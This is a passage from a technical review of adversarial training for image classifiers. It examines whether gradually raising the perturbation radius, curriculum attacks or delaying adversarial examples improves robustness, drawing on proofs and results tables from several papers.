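Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes, where each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and the score $w_k^\top x$. As the radius grows, the set of weights that classify every perturbed input correctly can only shrink, and moving the weights away from zero cannot lower the loss in more and more directions. Beyond some finite radius, no direction lowers the loss, so the constant classifier is optimal.

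Such a radius must exist because, once the ball around an image contains the all-zero input, the attacker can always choose that input. Every class then scores zero and the loss is $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The worst-case loss is therefore at least $\log K$ for any weights, and zero weights give exactly $\log K$. In the one-parameter model, the ball reaches zero at a radius of 1, where the left-hand slope changes sign.

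This argument guarantees failure only at a very large radius. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the ball may need a radius close to 1, about 32 times the usual 8/255, to contain the all-zero image. The constant classifier could become optimal at a smaller radius, but the theorem does not show that 8/255 is too large. The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks.

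### Gradients that change abruptly

For nonlinear models, Liu and colleagues assume that the loss $g(x, \theta)$ is smooth. It may change by at most $L_\theta$ per unit change in the parameters. Its gradient with respect to the parameters may change by at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ per unit change in the parameters and $L_{\theta x}$ per unit change in the input. Write $G_\epsilon(\theta)$ for the gradient of the adversarial loss, and let $\theta'$ be any other setting of the parameters. Then

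$$\|G_\epsilon(\theta') - G_\epsilon(\theta)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta' - \theta\| + 2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The first term arises because moving the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ changes the gradient even if the adversarial example stays the same. The second arises because the move may also make a different perturbation the worst one. Both perturbed inputs lie in the same ball of radius $\epsilon$, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Only the first term vanishes as $\theta'$ approaches $\theta$, so the gradient can jump between neighbouring points, and the possible jump grows in proportion to the radius. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

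In the one-parameter model, the worst input switches from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ as $\theta$ crosses zero. The gradient at $\theta = 0$ is $x/2$, which changes by one half per unit of input, so the second term allows a jump of $2\epsilon \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \epsilon$. The jump in the table, from 0.2 to 0.8 at a radius of 0.6, is exactly this size.

The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, the most common activation function, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero and so has a kink at zero. For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues add two constants to the bound to cover the jumps from these kinks, and they leave the term in $\epsilon$ unchanged.

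They also study the end of training with stochastic gradient descent, assuming a small constant step size and unbiased gradient estimates with bounded variance. In ordinary training on a smooth loss, the gradients tend to zero. In adversarial training, the proof shows only that gradients much larger than $\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ become uncommon. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't establish whether real networks end training with large gradients.

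### What happens in real networks

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 at several radii up to 8/255. In the first 2,000 parameter updates, a larger radius gave smaller gradients, and the parameters moved away from their starting values more slowly. The robust training error also fell more slowly, partly because each network was attacked at its own radius and a larger radius makes the task harder. Ngnawé and colleagues observe a related delay in fine-tuning, which also grows with the radius.

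In the last 2,000 updates, the pattern reversed. The gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but increased with the radius in adversarial training, so the weights of networks trained at a large radius were still changing. The MNIST networks showed the same patterns at the start and end of training.

Liu and colleagues then measured how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most curved direction, and a minimum with large eigenvalues is called "sharp". The top 20 eigenvalues grew with the radius. The overall scale of the loss cannot explain this, because at random parameters the average CIFAR-10 loss was nearly the same without an attack (2.3034) as at a radius of 8/255 (2.3071). Both are close to 2.3026, the loss of a constant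 classifier with ten classes.

A further test supports their claim that changes in the adversarial examples cause the abrupt gradients. They moved a trained network's parameters by equal amounts in opposite directions, attacked both versions and compared the perturbations. The perturbations were mostly alike when the parameters moved along a random direction, but differed greatly along the most curved direction, where the robust error also rose sharply.

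Narrow networks provide the most direct evidence that a ramp can help. A ReLU neuron is "dead" if it outputs zero for every training example. Adversarial training tends to produce dead neurons, because an attacker cannot change an output that is always zero. If a whole layer dies, the layers before it receive no gradient, and the layers after it receive the same input for every image. The network then assigns every image to the same class and cannot recover.

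Liu and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST at a target radius of 0.4, reducing its width factor from the usual 16 to as little as 2. At widths of 4 and 2, training with a constant radius failed to converge, while the linear and cosine ramps still gave competitive results. The narrow networks had enough capacity to become robust, but the constant radius prevented it. The same problem may explain why some of the small networks of Mądry and colleagues gave every input the same class. However, standard networks do converge at a constant 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so any gain from a ramp there must have a different cause.

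### When adversarial training stops resembling clean training

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, look for the radius at which adversarial training starts to behave differently from clean training. They first study linear regression with Gaussian inputs and an attack measured by Euclidean distance. The critical radius is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $n$ is the number of training examples. Starting from zero weights, clean and adversarial training follow almost the same path when the radius is far below this value, but different paths when it is far above. If the radius is far above it and $d/n$ stays away from zero as the dataset grows, the best weights shrink towards zero, and the model predicts zero for every input.

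Comparing entire training paths is impractical for deep networks, so Xing and colleagues compare losses. They define the critical radius $\epsilon^*$ as the largest radius at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than the clean test loss of an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, that clean test loss is 0.1837. The adversarial training loss is 0.1802 at a radius of 0.5/255 and 0.2148 at 1/255, so $\epsilon^*$ is about 0.5/255. The usual training radius is larger than $\epsilon^*$ on all four datasets they tested.

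| Dataset | Critical radius (units of 1/255) | Usual radius (units of 1/255) | Usual ÷ critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 8 | 8 |
| SVHN | 4.9 | 8 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 48 | 76.5 | 1.6 |

They also examined the clean loss between an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one. With a perturbation radius of 0.5/255, both networks lay in the same low-loss region, or basin. At 2/255 and 8/255, the adversarially trained network had moved out of it.

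A ramp passes through the clean-like range quickly. The linear ramp that reaches 8/255 at epoch 60 passes 0.5/255 before epoch 4, and the clipped cosine passes it at about epoch 11. If the benefit came only from starting in the clean basin, a few epochs of ordinary training followed by a jump to the full radius might work as well.

However, $\epsilon^*$ is calculated by comparing fully trained networks, so it cannot show which radius a network can handle in its third epoch. It is also a poor measure of how hard the optimisation is. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images instead of 50,000, it rises from 0.5/255 to 3.3/255, although fewer images do not make it easier to train a robust network. With fewer images, the clean network does worse on test data, which makes the benchmark loss easier to meet. Xing and colleagues describe $\epsilon^*$ as a diagnosis of adversarial training, not a rule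 for choosing the radius.

### Whether the path can change the result

Once a ramp reaches the target radius, the network trains on the same objective as in fixed-radius training. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report lower robust error for ramped networks at the end of training. If so, either the two methods reach different minima or at least one has not finished converging.

In a linear model, ramping up the radius does not change the final solution. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study logistic regression on two classes that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. They prove that under full-batch gradient descent with any constant step size, the weights converge to a single direction, the one with the largest margin against perturbed inputs. This direction depends on the data and the radius but not on the starting weights, so it is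 the same whether training at the final radius starts from the initial weights or from the weights at the end of a ramp.

A small starting radius could still matter in practice because convergence is extremely slow. The distance to the limiting direction shrinks in proportion to $\ln\ln t / \ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. This ratio is 0.28 after a thousand steps and still 0.19 after a million. A ramp that moved the weights in a useful direction could therefore produce a better classifier after any realistic training time, even though training with and without the ramp has the same limit. Feng and Paudice do not study a changing radius, so this benefit remains unproven.

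Deep networks have many minima, so the path could also have a permanent effect. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting points and searched for a low-loss curve connecting their parameters. They easily found flat curves for ordinary training and small radii, but at larger radii the curves passed through regions of higher loss. Such barriers make it harder for a network to leave a poor region, as a permanent effect would require. But two minima separated by a barrier can be equally robust. The experiment also did not compare a network trained with a ramped radius to one trained with a fixed radius.

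Training fixed-radius networks for longer would help distinguish the two possibilities. If their adversarial training loss eventually matched that of the ramped networks, the ramp would only have saved time. Test accuracy would be less reliable evidence, because Xing and colleagues found that overfitting late in training gets worse as the radius grows.

A radius ramp might help only by preventing large, harmful parameter updates at the start, which a smaller learning rate could also do. Liu and colleagues tested this on MNIST by keeping the radius at 0.4 and raising the learning rate from zero over the first 10 epochs. With a final learning rate of 0.0001, this was less accurate than a radius ramp. With 0.0003 and 0.001, it sometimes worked well and sometimes failed to converge. The comparison was biased towards the radius ramps, because they took 50 epochs or more to reach the target radius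 and were represented by their best result over several learning rates. Still, the failures suggest that a short learning-rate warm-up is not a reliable substitute.

The claim about sharper minima is less certain. When Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness under attack rose at first and later fell. In ordinary training, it usually rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and stayed there. Gradient descent on a simple quadratic loss becomes unstable above this curvature. The adversarially trained networks therefore ended up with flatter minima than the ordinary ones, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found.

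Feng and Paudice used the squared loss and computed each update from all the training images, while Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy and small batches. Either difference could change the result, and practical adversarial training is closer to Liu and colleagues' setup. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that a larger radius always gives sharper minima, or that a ramp helps by avoiding them.

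Ramps do not always help in practice either. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) describes a successful MNIST schedule that raises the radius by 0.01 per epoch and stops when the training loss suddenly jumps. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, several linear and exponential ramps all gave either poor robust accuracy or overfitting. An easier start is evidently not enough if the rest of the training recipe is unsuitable.

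Finally, the optimisation argument gives no reason to overshoot the target radius. It implies that raising the radius from 8/255 to 10/255 late in training should make the gradients more erratic just when the network needs to converge. Ye and colleagues overshoot for other reasons, so an overshoot could work or fail whether or not the optimisation argument is right.

### Easy examples first

Another explanation comes from curriculum learning, the practice of training a model on easy examples before hard ones. Unlike the argument of Liu and colleagues, which concerns the shape of the loss, this explanation concerns what the network learns from its early examples. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which introduced friendly adversarial training, applies the idea to attacks, so that the network learns from mild adversarial examples first and gradually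 adapts to stronger ones.

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) raises the concern that a network trained on a strong attack from the start will overfit to that attack and do worse on test data. Training therefore begins with clean images, and the attack gets more steps only when the network is accurate against the current attack. The timing of each increase depends on the network's progress, unlike in a global schedule.

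Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, object that more steps do not always make a stronger example. They instead measure how close an attack is to solving the inner maximisation:

$$c(\delta) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 - \langle \delta, \nabla_x L \rangle$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient at the perturbed input and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of its entries. If the gradient were constant, the first term would be the largest increase in loss that any perturbation in the ball could give, and the second would be the increase from the current perturbation. A value of zero means that following the gradient cannot increase the loss any further within the ball.

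The two-pixel attack from the first section had a radius of 8, a perturbation of (+7, −3) and a gradient of (0.40, −0.02). The first term is 8 × 0.42 = 3.36 and the second is 2.80 + 0.06 = 2.86, so $c$ = 0.50. If the gradient stayed the same, $c$ would fall to 0.06 after the next step, to (+8, −5).

In their dynamic training, PGD stops perturbing an example once $c$ falls to a limit. On CIFAR-10, this limit starts at 0.5 and decreases linearly to zero at epoch 100 of 120. The two-pixel attack would stop at (+7, −3) in the first epoch but take another step at epoch 50, when the limit is 0.25. The radius stays at 8/255 throughout, so only the quality of the attack changes.

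The table compares this method with fixed-radius training and the step-count curriculum.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | Fixed attack | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| 8-layer | More steps over time | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| 8-layer | Dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide residual | Fixed attack | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide residual | More steps over time | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
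| Wide residual | Dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training gained two to three points of accuracy under PGD-20 but less than one under C&W. The step-count curriculum gained almost nothing under PGD-20 and lost accuracy under C&W. These tests predate AutoAttack, and the results don't include standard deviations, so they give only moderate support to the curriculum explanation.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training on very hard examples too early may stop a network from learning useful features, or push it towards overly complex ones. They call the interaction between the early and late stages of training an open problem.

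### Telling the two explanations apart

Results from an ordinary ramp cannot show whether any benefit comes from easier examples or from a smoother loss, because a small radius produces both. The two mechanisms may also be linked. *SAT* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2020) analyses the Hessian of the adversarial loss and uses a curriculum to make the loss smoother.

A better test keeps the full radius but begins with a weaker attack. Wang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 by replacing PGD with a single step of size $\epsilon$ for the first 20 of 120 epochs. This significantly improved final robustness. The later PGD attacks also came closer to solving the inner problem, with more than 35% of the density of $c$ between 0 and 0.1, compared with less than 30% when training used PGD from the start.

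This result favours the curriculum explanation. The bound of Liu and colleagues has the same $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ term for one-step and PGD examples, because it depends only on how far apart two points in the ball can be. By that bound, the weaker attack should not have made optimisation easier. But the bound describes the worst case, and one-step examples may cause smaller jumps in the gradient in practice. Measuring the early gradients under both attacks would show whether they do.

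*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) compares several warm-ups on an unusual problem in which each label names a class that the image does not belong to. One warm-up raised the radius and the step size together, another raised the radius and the number of steps, and a third raised only the number of steps. The first two performed about equally well, but the second was unstable in some runs. The suggested cause is high gradient variance at a large radius, which is closer to the optimisation argument. Since the radius rose in both, their similar performance does not show whether the small initial radius was necessary.

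The opposite test would keep the radius and the attack at full strength and change only the order of the images, starting with those far from the decision boundary. If the curriculum explanation is right, this should help, even though the $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ term stays the same. If a smaller radius helped but easier images and weaker attacks did not, the optimisation argument would be the better explanation.

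## Effects when training from scratch

Both explanations predict that a ramp should give a better network than fixed-radius training, but experiments support this only in some settings. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ramp usually raises a residual network's clean accuracy slightly and barely changes its robustness. The gains are larger for networks that are hard to train and at radii where fixed-radius training fails. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and several measure robustness only with PGD.

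### Periodic adversarial scheduling

Liu and colleagues compared a constant radius with their linear and cosine ramps. Their full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, restarts the ramp during training, but they also ran each ramp without restarts. The runs without restarts give a cleaner comparison because each produces a single network.

The table gives their error rates (100 minus accuracy) in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The radius is 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD takes 50 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The APGD columns give the error under AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD with its two losses, cross-entropy (CE) and a scale-free loss (DLR). VGG is a stack of convolutional layers without the shortcut connections of ResNet18.

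| Network | Schedule | Clean | PGD | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Constant | 1.56 (0.17) | 8.58 (0.89) | 15.18 (1.55) | 14.70 (1.36) | 19.58 (0.45) |
| LeNet, MNIST | Cosine | 1.08 (0.02) | 6.64 (0.70) | 14.36 (1.34) | 13.46 (1.29) | 16.78 (0.25) |
| LeNet, MNIST | Linear | 1.06 (0.06) | 6.69 (0.59) | 13.91 (1.50) | 13.17 (1.20) | 17.05 (0.47) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Constant | 28.25 (0.47) | 56.22 (0.43) | 58.18 (0.46) | 58.65 (0.69) | 54.37 (0.29) |
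| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Cosine | 25.06 (0.19) | 56.06 (0.48) | 57.83 (0.45) | 58.88 (0.16) | 53.95 (0.15) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Linear | 23.56 (0.95) | 56.09 (0.14) | 57.74 (0.16) | 58.39 (0.18) | 53.66 (0.24) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Constant | 18.62 (0.06) | 55.00 (0.08) | 57.26 (0.13) | 56.60 (0.25) | 50.59 (0.19) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Cosine | 18.43 (0.26) | 53.95 (0.23) | 56.16 (0.18) | 55.77 (0.24) | 49.60 (0.18) |
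| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Linear | 18.55 (0.14) | 53.46 (0.20) | 55.69 (0.17) | 55.45 (0.22) | 49.66 (0.28) |

On MNIST, the linear ramp lowered clean error from 1.56% to 1.06% and error under PGD from 8.58% to 6.69%. However, PGD greatly overstates the robustness of all three MNIST networks. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, fools them more than twice as often, a sign of gradient masking. The best evidence in the table for a gain on MNIST is that the ramp also lowered error under Square Attack by 2.53 points, with standard deviations below half a point.

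On CIFAR-10, the linear ramp lowered VGG's clean error by 4.69 points but its error under PGD by only 0.13, which is well within the noise. An attack can still change the network's answer on nearly all of the additional clean images it classifies correctly. ResNet18's clean error hardly changed, but its error under PGD fell from 55.00% to 53.46%. This gain is about the same size under both versions of APGD and under Square Attack, so it doesn't depend on one weak attack.

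Liu and colleagues describe the ramps as consistently better than a constant radius. Their results allow 60 comparisons of a ramp with a constant radius, including the runs with restarts and a column for PGD with 100 steps. The ramp has the lower error in 59 of them. The exception is VGG under APGD-DLR, where the error is 58.88% with the cosine ramp and 58.65% with the constant radius, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the constant runs. The comparisons are far from independent, because each group of six comes from the same networks.

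Restarts lowered robust error much more than the ramp did, mainly because the restarted runs combined three saved networks into an ensemble. With a constant radius, restarts and the ensemble cut ResNet18's error under PGD from 55.00% to 48.98%. Adding the linear ramp lowered it to 48.60%, so the ramp contributed only 0.38 points of the 6.40-point improvement. For VGG, it contributed 1.21 of 3.19 points. Restarts also raised ResNet18's clean error, from 18.62% to 21.00% with a constant radius and from 18.55% to 20.26% with the linear ramp.

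Ramps also worked over a wider range of learning rates. Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks for 100 epochs at several constant learning rates. The ramps sped up training at low rates and kept it from diverging at high ones. For someone who can do only one or two runs, this may matter more than a point of accuracy. The measured benefit of a ramp therefore also depends on how carefully the experimenter tuned the baseline.

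### Short ramps on residual networks

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a ramp in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, among many training details that papers often leave unexamined. Only two of the 21 earlier recipes they surveyed gradually strengthened the attack. The researchers trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs and raised the radius linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

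| Network | Ramp | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 epochs | 82.64 | 53.65 | 48.44 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 epochs | 82.75 | 53.27 | 48.17 |
| ResNet-18 | 20 epochs | 82.78 | 53.62 | 48.48 |
| Wide residual | None | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Wide residual | 10 epochs | 86.66 | 56.25 | 51.88 |
| Wide residual | 15 epochs | 86.43 | 56.37 | 52.06 |
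| Wide residual | 20 epochs | 86.73 | 55.65 | 51.70 |

Pang and colleagues describe the effect of ramping the radius as limited. All six ramps raised clean accuracy, by 0.12 to 0.66 points, and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, by 0.03 to 0.49 points. The losses may not be real, because the three ramps for each network were compared with the same single baseline run. Six runs with a learning-rate warm-up and no radius ramp also scored below these two baselines under AutoAttack, so the baselines may have scored unusually high by chance.

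Other settings affect robust accuracy far more than a ramp does. Pang and colleagues found that a slight change in weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Two papers may therefore disagree about how much a ramp helps because their other settings differ.

Pang and colleagues also tried friendly adversarial training, a curriculum that stops each attack early and lets it run further as training proceeds. It changed the results more than the radius ramp did. On ResNet-18 it raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about two to two and a half. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than one point, so testing with PGD alone would have hidden most of the drop in robustness.

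The length of the ramp is one of two differences that could explain why Liu and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points for ResNet18 when Pang and colleagues found none. With a single period of 200 epochs, the formula of Liu and colleagues raises the radius to 8/255 by epoch 100, halfway through the run. The longest ramp of Pang and colleagues takes less than a fifth of their run.

The other is which network they tested. Liu and colleagues tested the network from the last epoch, while Pang and colleagues tested the version saved during training that had the best accuracy under PGD-10. This choice matters because adversarial training overfits badly. Late in a run, the network keeps improving on its training images while becoming less robust on new ones. With a constant radius, Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 had 45.00% accuracy under PGD and Pang and colleagues' had 53.58%, although their clean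 accuracies differ by only about one point. Overfitting probably accounts for much of the gap in accuracy under PGD.

If so, the ramp may have helped Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 mainly by giving it fewer epochs at the full radius in which to overfit. Stopping early would then give the same benefit or more, and a ramp would add little to early stopping. Testing the best saved network from each of their runs would settle this.

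Later results on wide residual networks are consistent with those of Pang and colleagues, even for long ramps. In an ablation by Ye and colleagues, a linear ramp without interpolation slightly raised clean accuracy, and any change in accuracy under AutoAttack was within the noise. Fakorede and colleagues also report that training for 80 epochs at 4/255 helped protect clean accuracy, although their networks then trained with larger perturbation budgets than usual.

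### Vision transformers

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found a much larger effect. They trained XCiT-N12, a small vision transformer with 3 million parameters, on 100 classes of ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. Training succeeded at a constant radius but was difficult in the first few epochs, so they tried increasing the radius linearly over different numbers of epochs.

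| Ramp | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.46 | 30.48 |
| 5 epochs | 52.04 | 32.86 |
| 10 epochs | 54.62 | 33.84 |
| 20 epochs | 56.10 | 34.88 |
| 30 epochs | 56.12 | 34.54 |

Ramping up the maximum perturbation radius over 20 epochs raised clean accuracy by 7.64 points and robust accuracy by 4.40 points, and a longer ramp brought no further gain. No standard deviations are reported, but accuracy rose steadily as the ramp lengthened from 0 to 20 epochs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The full AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracies.

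The effect almost vanished at a larger scale. On the full ImageNet, a 10-epoch ramp raised the clean accuracy of a 26-million-parameter version of the same transformer from 71.68% to 71.98%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.70% to 29.36%. The gain of 0.66 points under AutoAttack is close to the sampling error of a single accuracy at this level, which is about 0.6 points on the 5,000 test images that RobustBench uses. Replacing heavy data augmentation with light augmentation then added 9.42 points under AutoAttack, and stronger weight decay added another 3.00.

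Debenedetti and colleagues added the ramp first, while the recipe still used heavy augmentation and weak weight decay. They did not test the finished recipe without it. Heavy augmentation already makes the images harder to learn, so starting with small perturbations may help more with it than without it. For the other transformers in their study, they changed the augmentation together with the ramp, and sometimes the weight decay too, so the ramp's share of those gains is unknown.

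One proposed explanation for the small transformer's gain is its weak inductive bias, meaning that its architecture contains few built-in assumptions about images. A convolutional layer detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image, whereas a transformer has to learn from the data which patches belong together. Strong perturbations in the first epochs could make this harder to learn. On this view, residual networks gain little because convolution already builds in some of the structure that a transformer has to learn.

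The explanation fits the results of Pang and colleagues but fits others poorly. VGG is also convolutional, and its clean accuracy rose by almost five points in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The larger XCiT gained almost nothing, although it has the same kind of architecture as the small one. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, failed to train with heavy augmentation, with or without a radius ramp, but reached 44.44% accuracy under AutoAttack with light augmentation and strong weight decay.

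How easily the network trains may matter more than whether it uses convolution. VGG lacks the shortcut connections that help gradients reach the early layers of a ResNet. XCiT-N12 is very small, and the networks that failed at a constant radius on MNIST were also narrow. The amount of data may matter too. The full ImageNet is ten times larger, so each epoch contains ten times as many updates, and a network that learns little in its first few thousand updates has much more time to recover. Separating these causes would require training small and large networks, both convolutional and non-convolutional, on the same data with and without a ramp.

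A radius ramp is also only one way to make the start of training gentler. Debenedetti and colleagues report that an earlier team could not train DeiT-S, another transformer, with heavy augmentation at a constant radius. Their own version trained successfully and reached 32.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspect this was because their learning-rate warm-up lasted ten epochs instead of five.

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports on a warm-up that leaves the radius unchanged. The warm-up improved accuracy under AutoAttack for four kinds of transformer on CIFAR-10, and the gain was similar whether it lasted 5 or 25 epochs. For a small DeiT trained with TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 78.70% to 80.24% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.25% to 47.02%. Transformers seem to benefit from an easier start, but there is little evidence that a small radius is the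 best way to provide one.

### Radii too large for a fixed start

Ramping up the radius makes the clearest difference at radii where fixed-radius training fails outright. Ding and colleagues offer an explanation in *MMA Training* (2018), using the distance $d_i$ from an example to the decision boundary. Lowering the loss on the perturbed example raises a lower bound on $d_i$ when the training radius is smaller than $d_i$, but only an upper bound when the radius is larger, so the boundary may even move closer. For example, the loss at a radius of 24/255 can fall while an image's distance to the boundary shrinks from 3/255 to 2/255.

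At the start of training, almost every example is close to the decision boundary, so any large radius exceeds nearly all of the examples' distances to it. Increasing the radius gradually gives these distances time to grow first. The proof uses a loss based on the gap between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the correct class, and it applies only approximately to cross-entropy.

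Ding and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with PGDLS, their method that increases the radius linearly, using final radii of 8, 16 and 24 (in units of 1/255). They attacked each image ten times directly and 310 times with perturbations made on 31 other networks. They counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. The table gives accuracy in per cent at three test radii.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
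|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| Ramp to 8/255 | 85.63 | 46.19 | 12.22 | 1.48 |
| Fixed at 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| Ramp to 16/255 | 70.68 | 47.00 | 21.72 | 6.54 |
| Fixed at 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| Ramp to 24/255 | 58.36 | 41.13 | 23.76 | 9.66 |

At 8/255 and 16/255, the ramp made little difference. It added 0.49 and 1.82 points of clean accuracy, respectively, and slightly lowered robust accuracy at the radius used in training. At 24/255, the ramp produced a classifier with 58.36% clean accuracy, while the fixed radius produced one barely better than giving every image the same class, which would score 10% on ten equally common classes.

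However, the ramp did not make the network robust at 24/255. Under attack at that radius, the ramped network scored 9.66% and the failed one 9.69%, both at chance. The ramp helped only at smaller test radii. At 16/255, the network ramped to 24/255 scored 23.76%, the highest of the six. That was only about one point above fixed-radius training at 16/255, and the ramped network's clean accuracy was more than ten points lower.

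*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) also increases the radius during training to reach large targets on CIFAR-10. Part of the increase, from 12/255 to 16/255, happens in the last quarter of training. The weight of the adversarial term in the loss doubles from 1.5 to 3 over the same epochs, so the results don't show how much the schedule alone contributes.

### Iterative adversarial training and its stopping rule

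Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban studied the same failure on MNIST in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. In their experiments, training at a fixed radius above about 0.35 did not reduce the training loss, and changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate did not help. Their remedy, iterative adversarial training, starts at a radius of zero and raises it by 0.01 per epoch, reaching 0.4 after 40 epochs.

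The resulting network scored 98% on clean images, 95% under PGD with 200 steps at a radius of 0.3, and 91% at 0.4. The comparison network scored 15% at 0.4, but it had trained at a fixed 0.3, so the 76-point gap greatly exaggerates the benefit of ramping the radius. Whether a fixed radius fails also depends on the training recipe. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary LeNet at a constant 0.4, and it reached 91.42% accuracy under PGD.

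Iterative training also provides a rule for when to stop raising the radius. The trainer plots the adversarial training loss after every epoch and stops the increases as soon as the loss rises sharply. A small rise is normal because each new radius makes the task slightly harder, but a sudden jump suggests that the network can no longer adapt. The rule needs no extra attacks, because training already computes this loss, but the trainer has to judge by eye whether a jump is large enough to stop.

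A network can reach a low training loss without being robust, so the rule can stop too late. Shaeiri and colleagues had this problem with a related method that trains at 0.3 and then continues at a larger radius for five epochs. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image grey, so no classifier should beat chance. Their network still reached 80% accuracy at 0.5 under the PGD attack used in training, because it had adapted to that weak attack. Its accuracy fell to 30% under a finer attack with 1,000 steps, and to 14–20% under an attack that used the full gradient instead of its sign. The network they trained up to 0.4 withstood the same stronger attacks.

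Shaeiri and colleagues' two-stage method did better on CIFAR-10 than the ramps they had tried, all of which failed. They trained a ResNet-50 at 8/255 for 150 epochs and then at 16/255 for five more. Accuracy under PGD at 16/255 rose from 18% to 32%, and clean accuracy fell from 87% to 75%. When the second stage used 32/255 instead, accuracy was 16% at that radius and only 33% on clean images.

The two-stage results suggest that a network needs to become robust at a moderate radius before it can learn from a much larger one. Starting from the weights of a network trained only on clean data did not work at these large radii. A continuous ramp on CIFAR-10 may have failed because it spent too few epochs at each radius, although Shaeiri and colleagues do not test this explanation.

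### Delaying adversarial examples to save computation

At the usual radius, training on clean images first works well enough to save a lot of time. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma) proposes delayed adversarial training, which uses only clean images up to a switching epoch $S$ and attacks at the full radius after that. This is the two-hinge schedule with both hinges at epoch $S$.

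Their motivation was a test in which they adversarially trained a wide residual network, saved its parameters at each epoch, and attacked the final network with perturbations made on the earlier versions. The final network classified examples from the first epochs almost as accurately as clean images. They conclude that early adversarial examples contribute little. The test alone cannot show this, since the network might resist those examples because it trained on them. Networks trained without them were about as robust, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

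The program chooses $S$ automatically. It switches after the first clean epoch whose training loss is within $D$ per cent of the average over the previous $W$ epochs, which indicates that clean training has levelled off. The switch must also come before the first cut in the learning rate. In the CIFAR-10 runs, which cut the rate at epoch 100, switching at epochs 55 to 85 worked well. Switching at 102 or 120 lowered both clean and robust accuracy, because the learning rate was by then too small for the network to adapt enough to the attacks.

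The table compares delayed training with fixed-radius training. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD with 10 steps and a radius of 8/255, except on MNIST, where PGD uses 40 steps and a radius of 0.3.

| Network and data | Hours: fixed | Hours: delayed | Robust: fixed | Robust: delayed | Clean: fixed | Clean: delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
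| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
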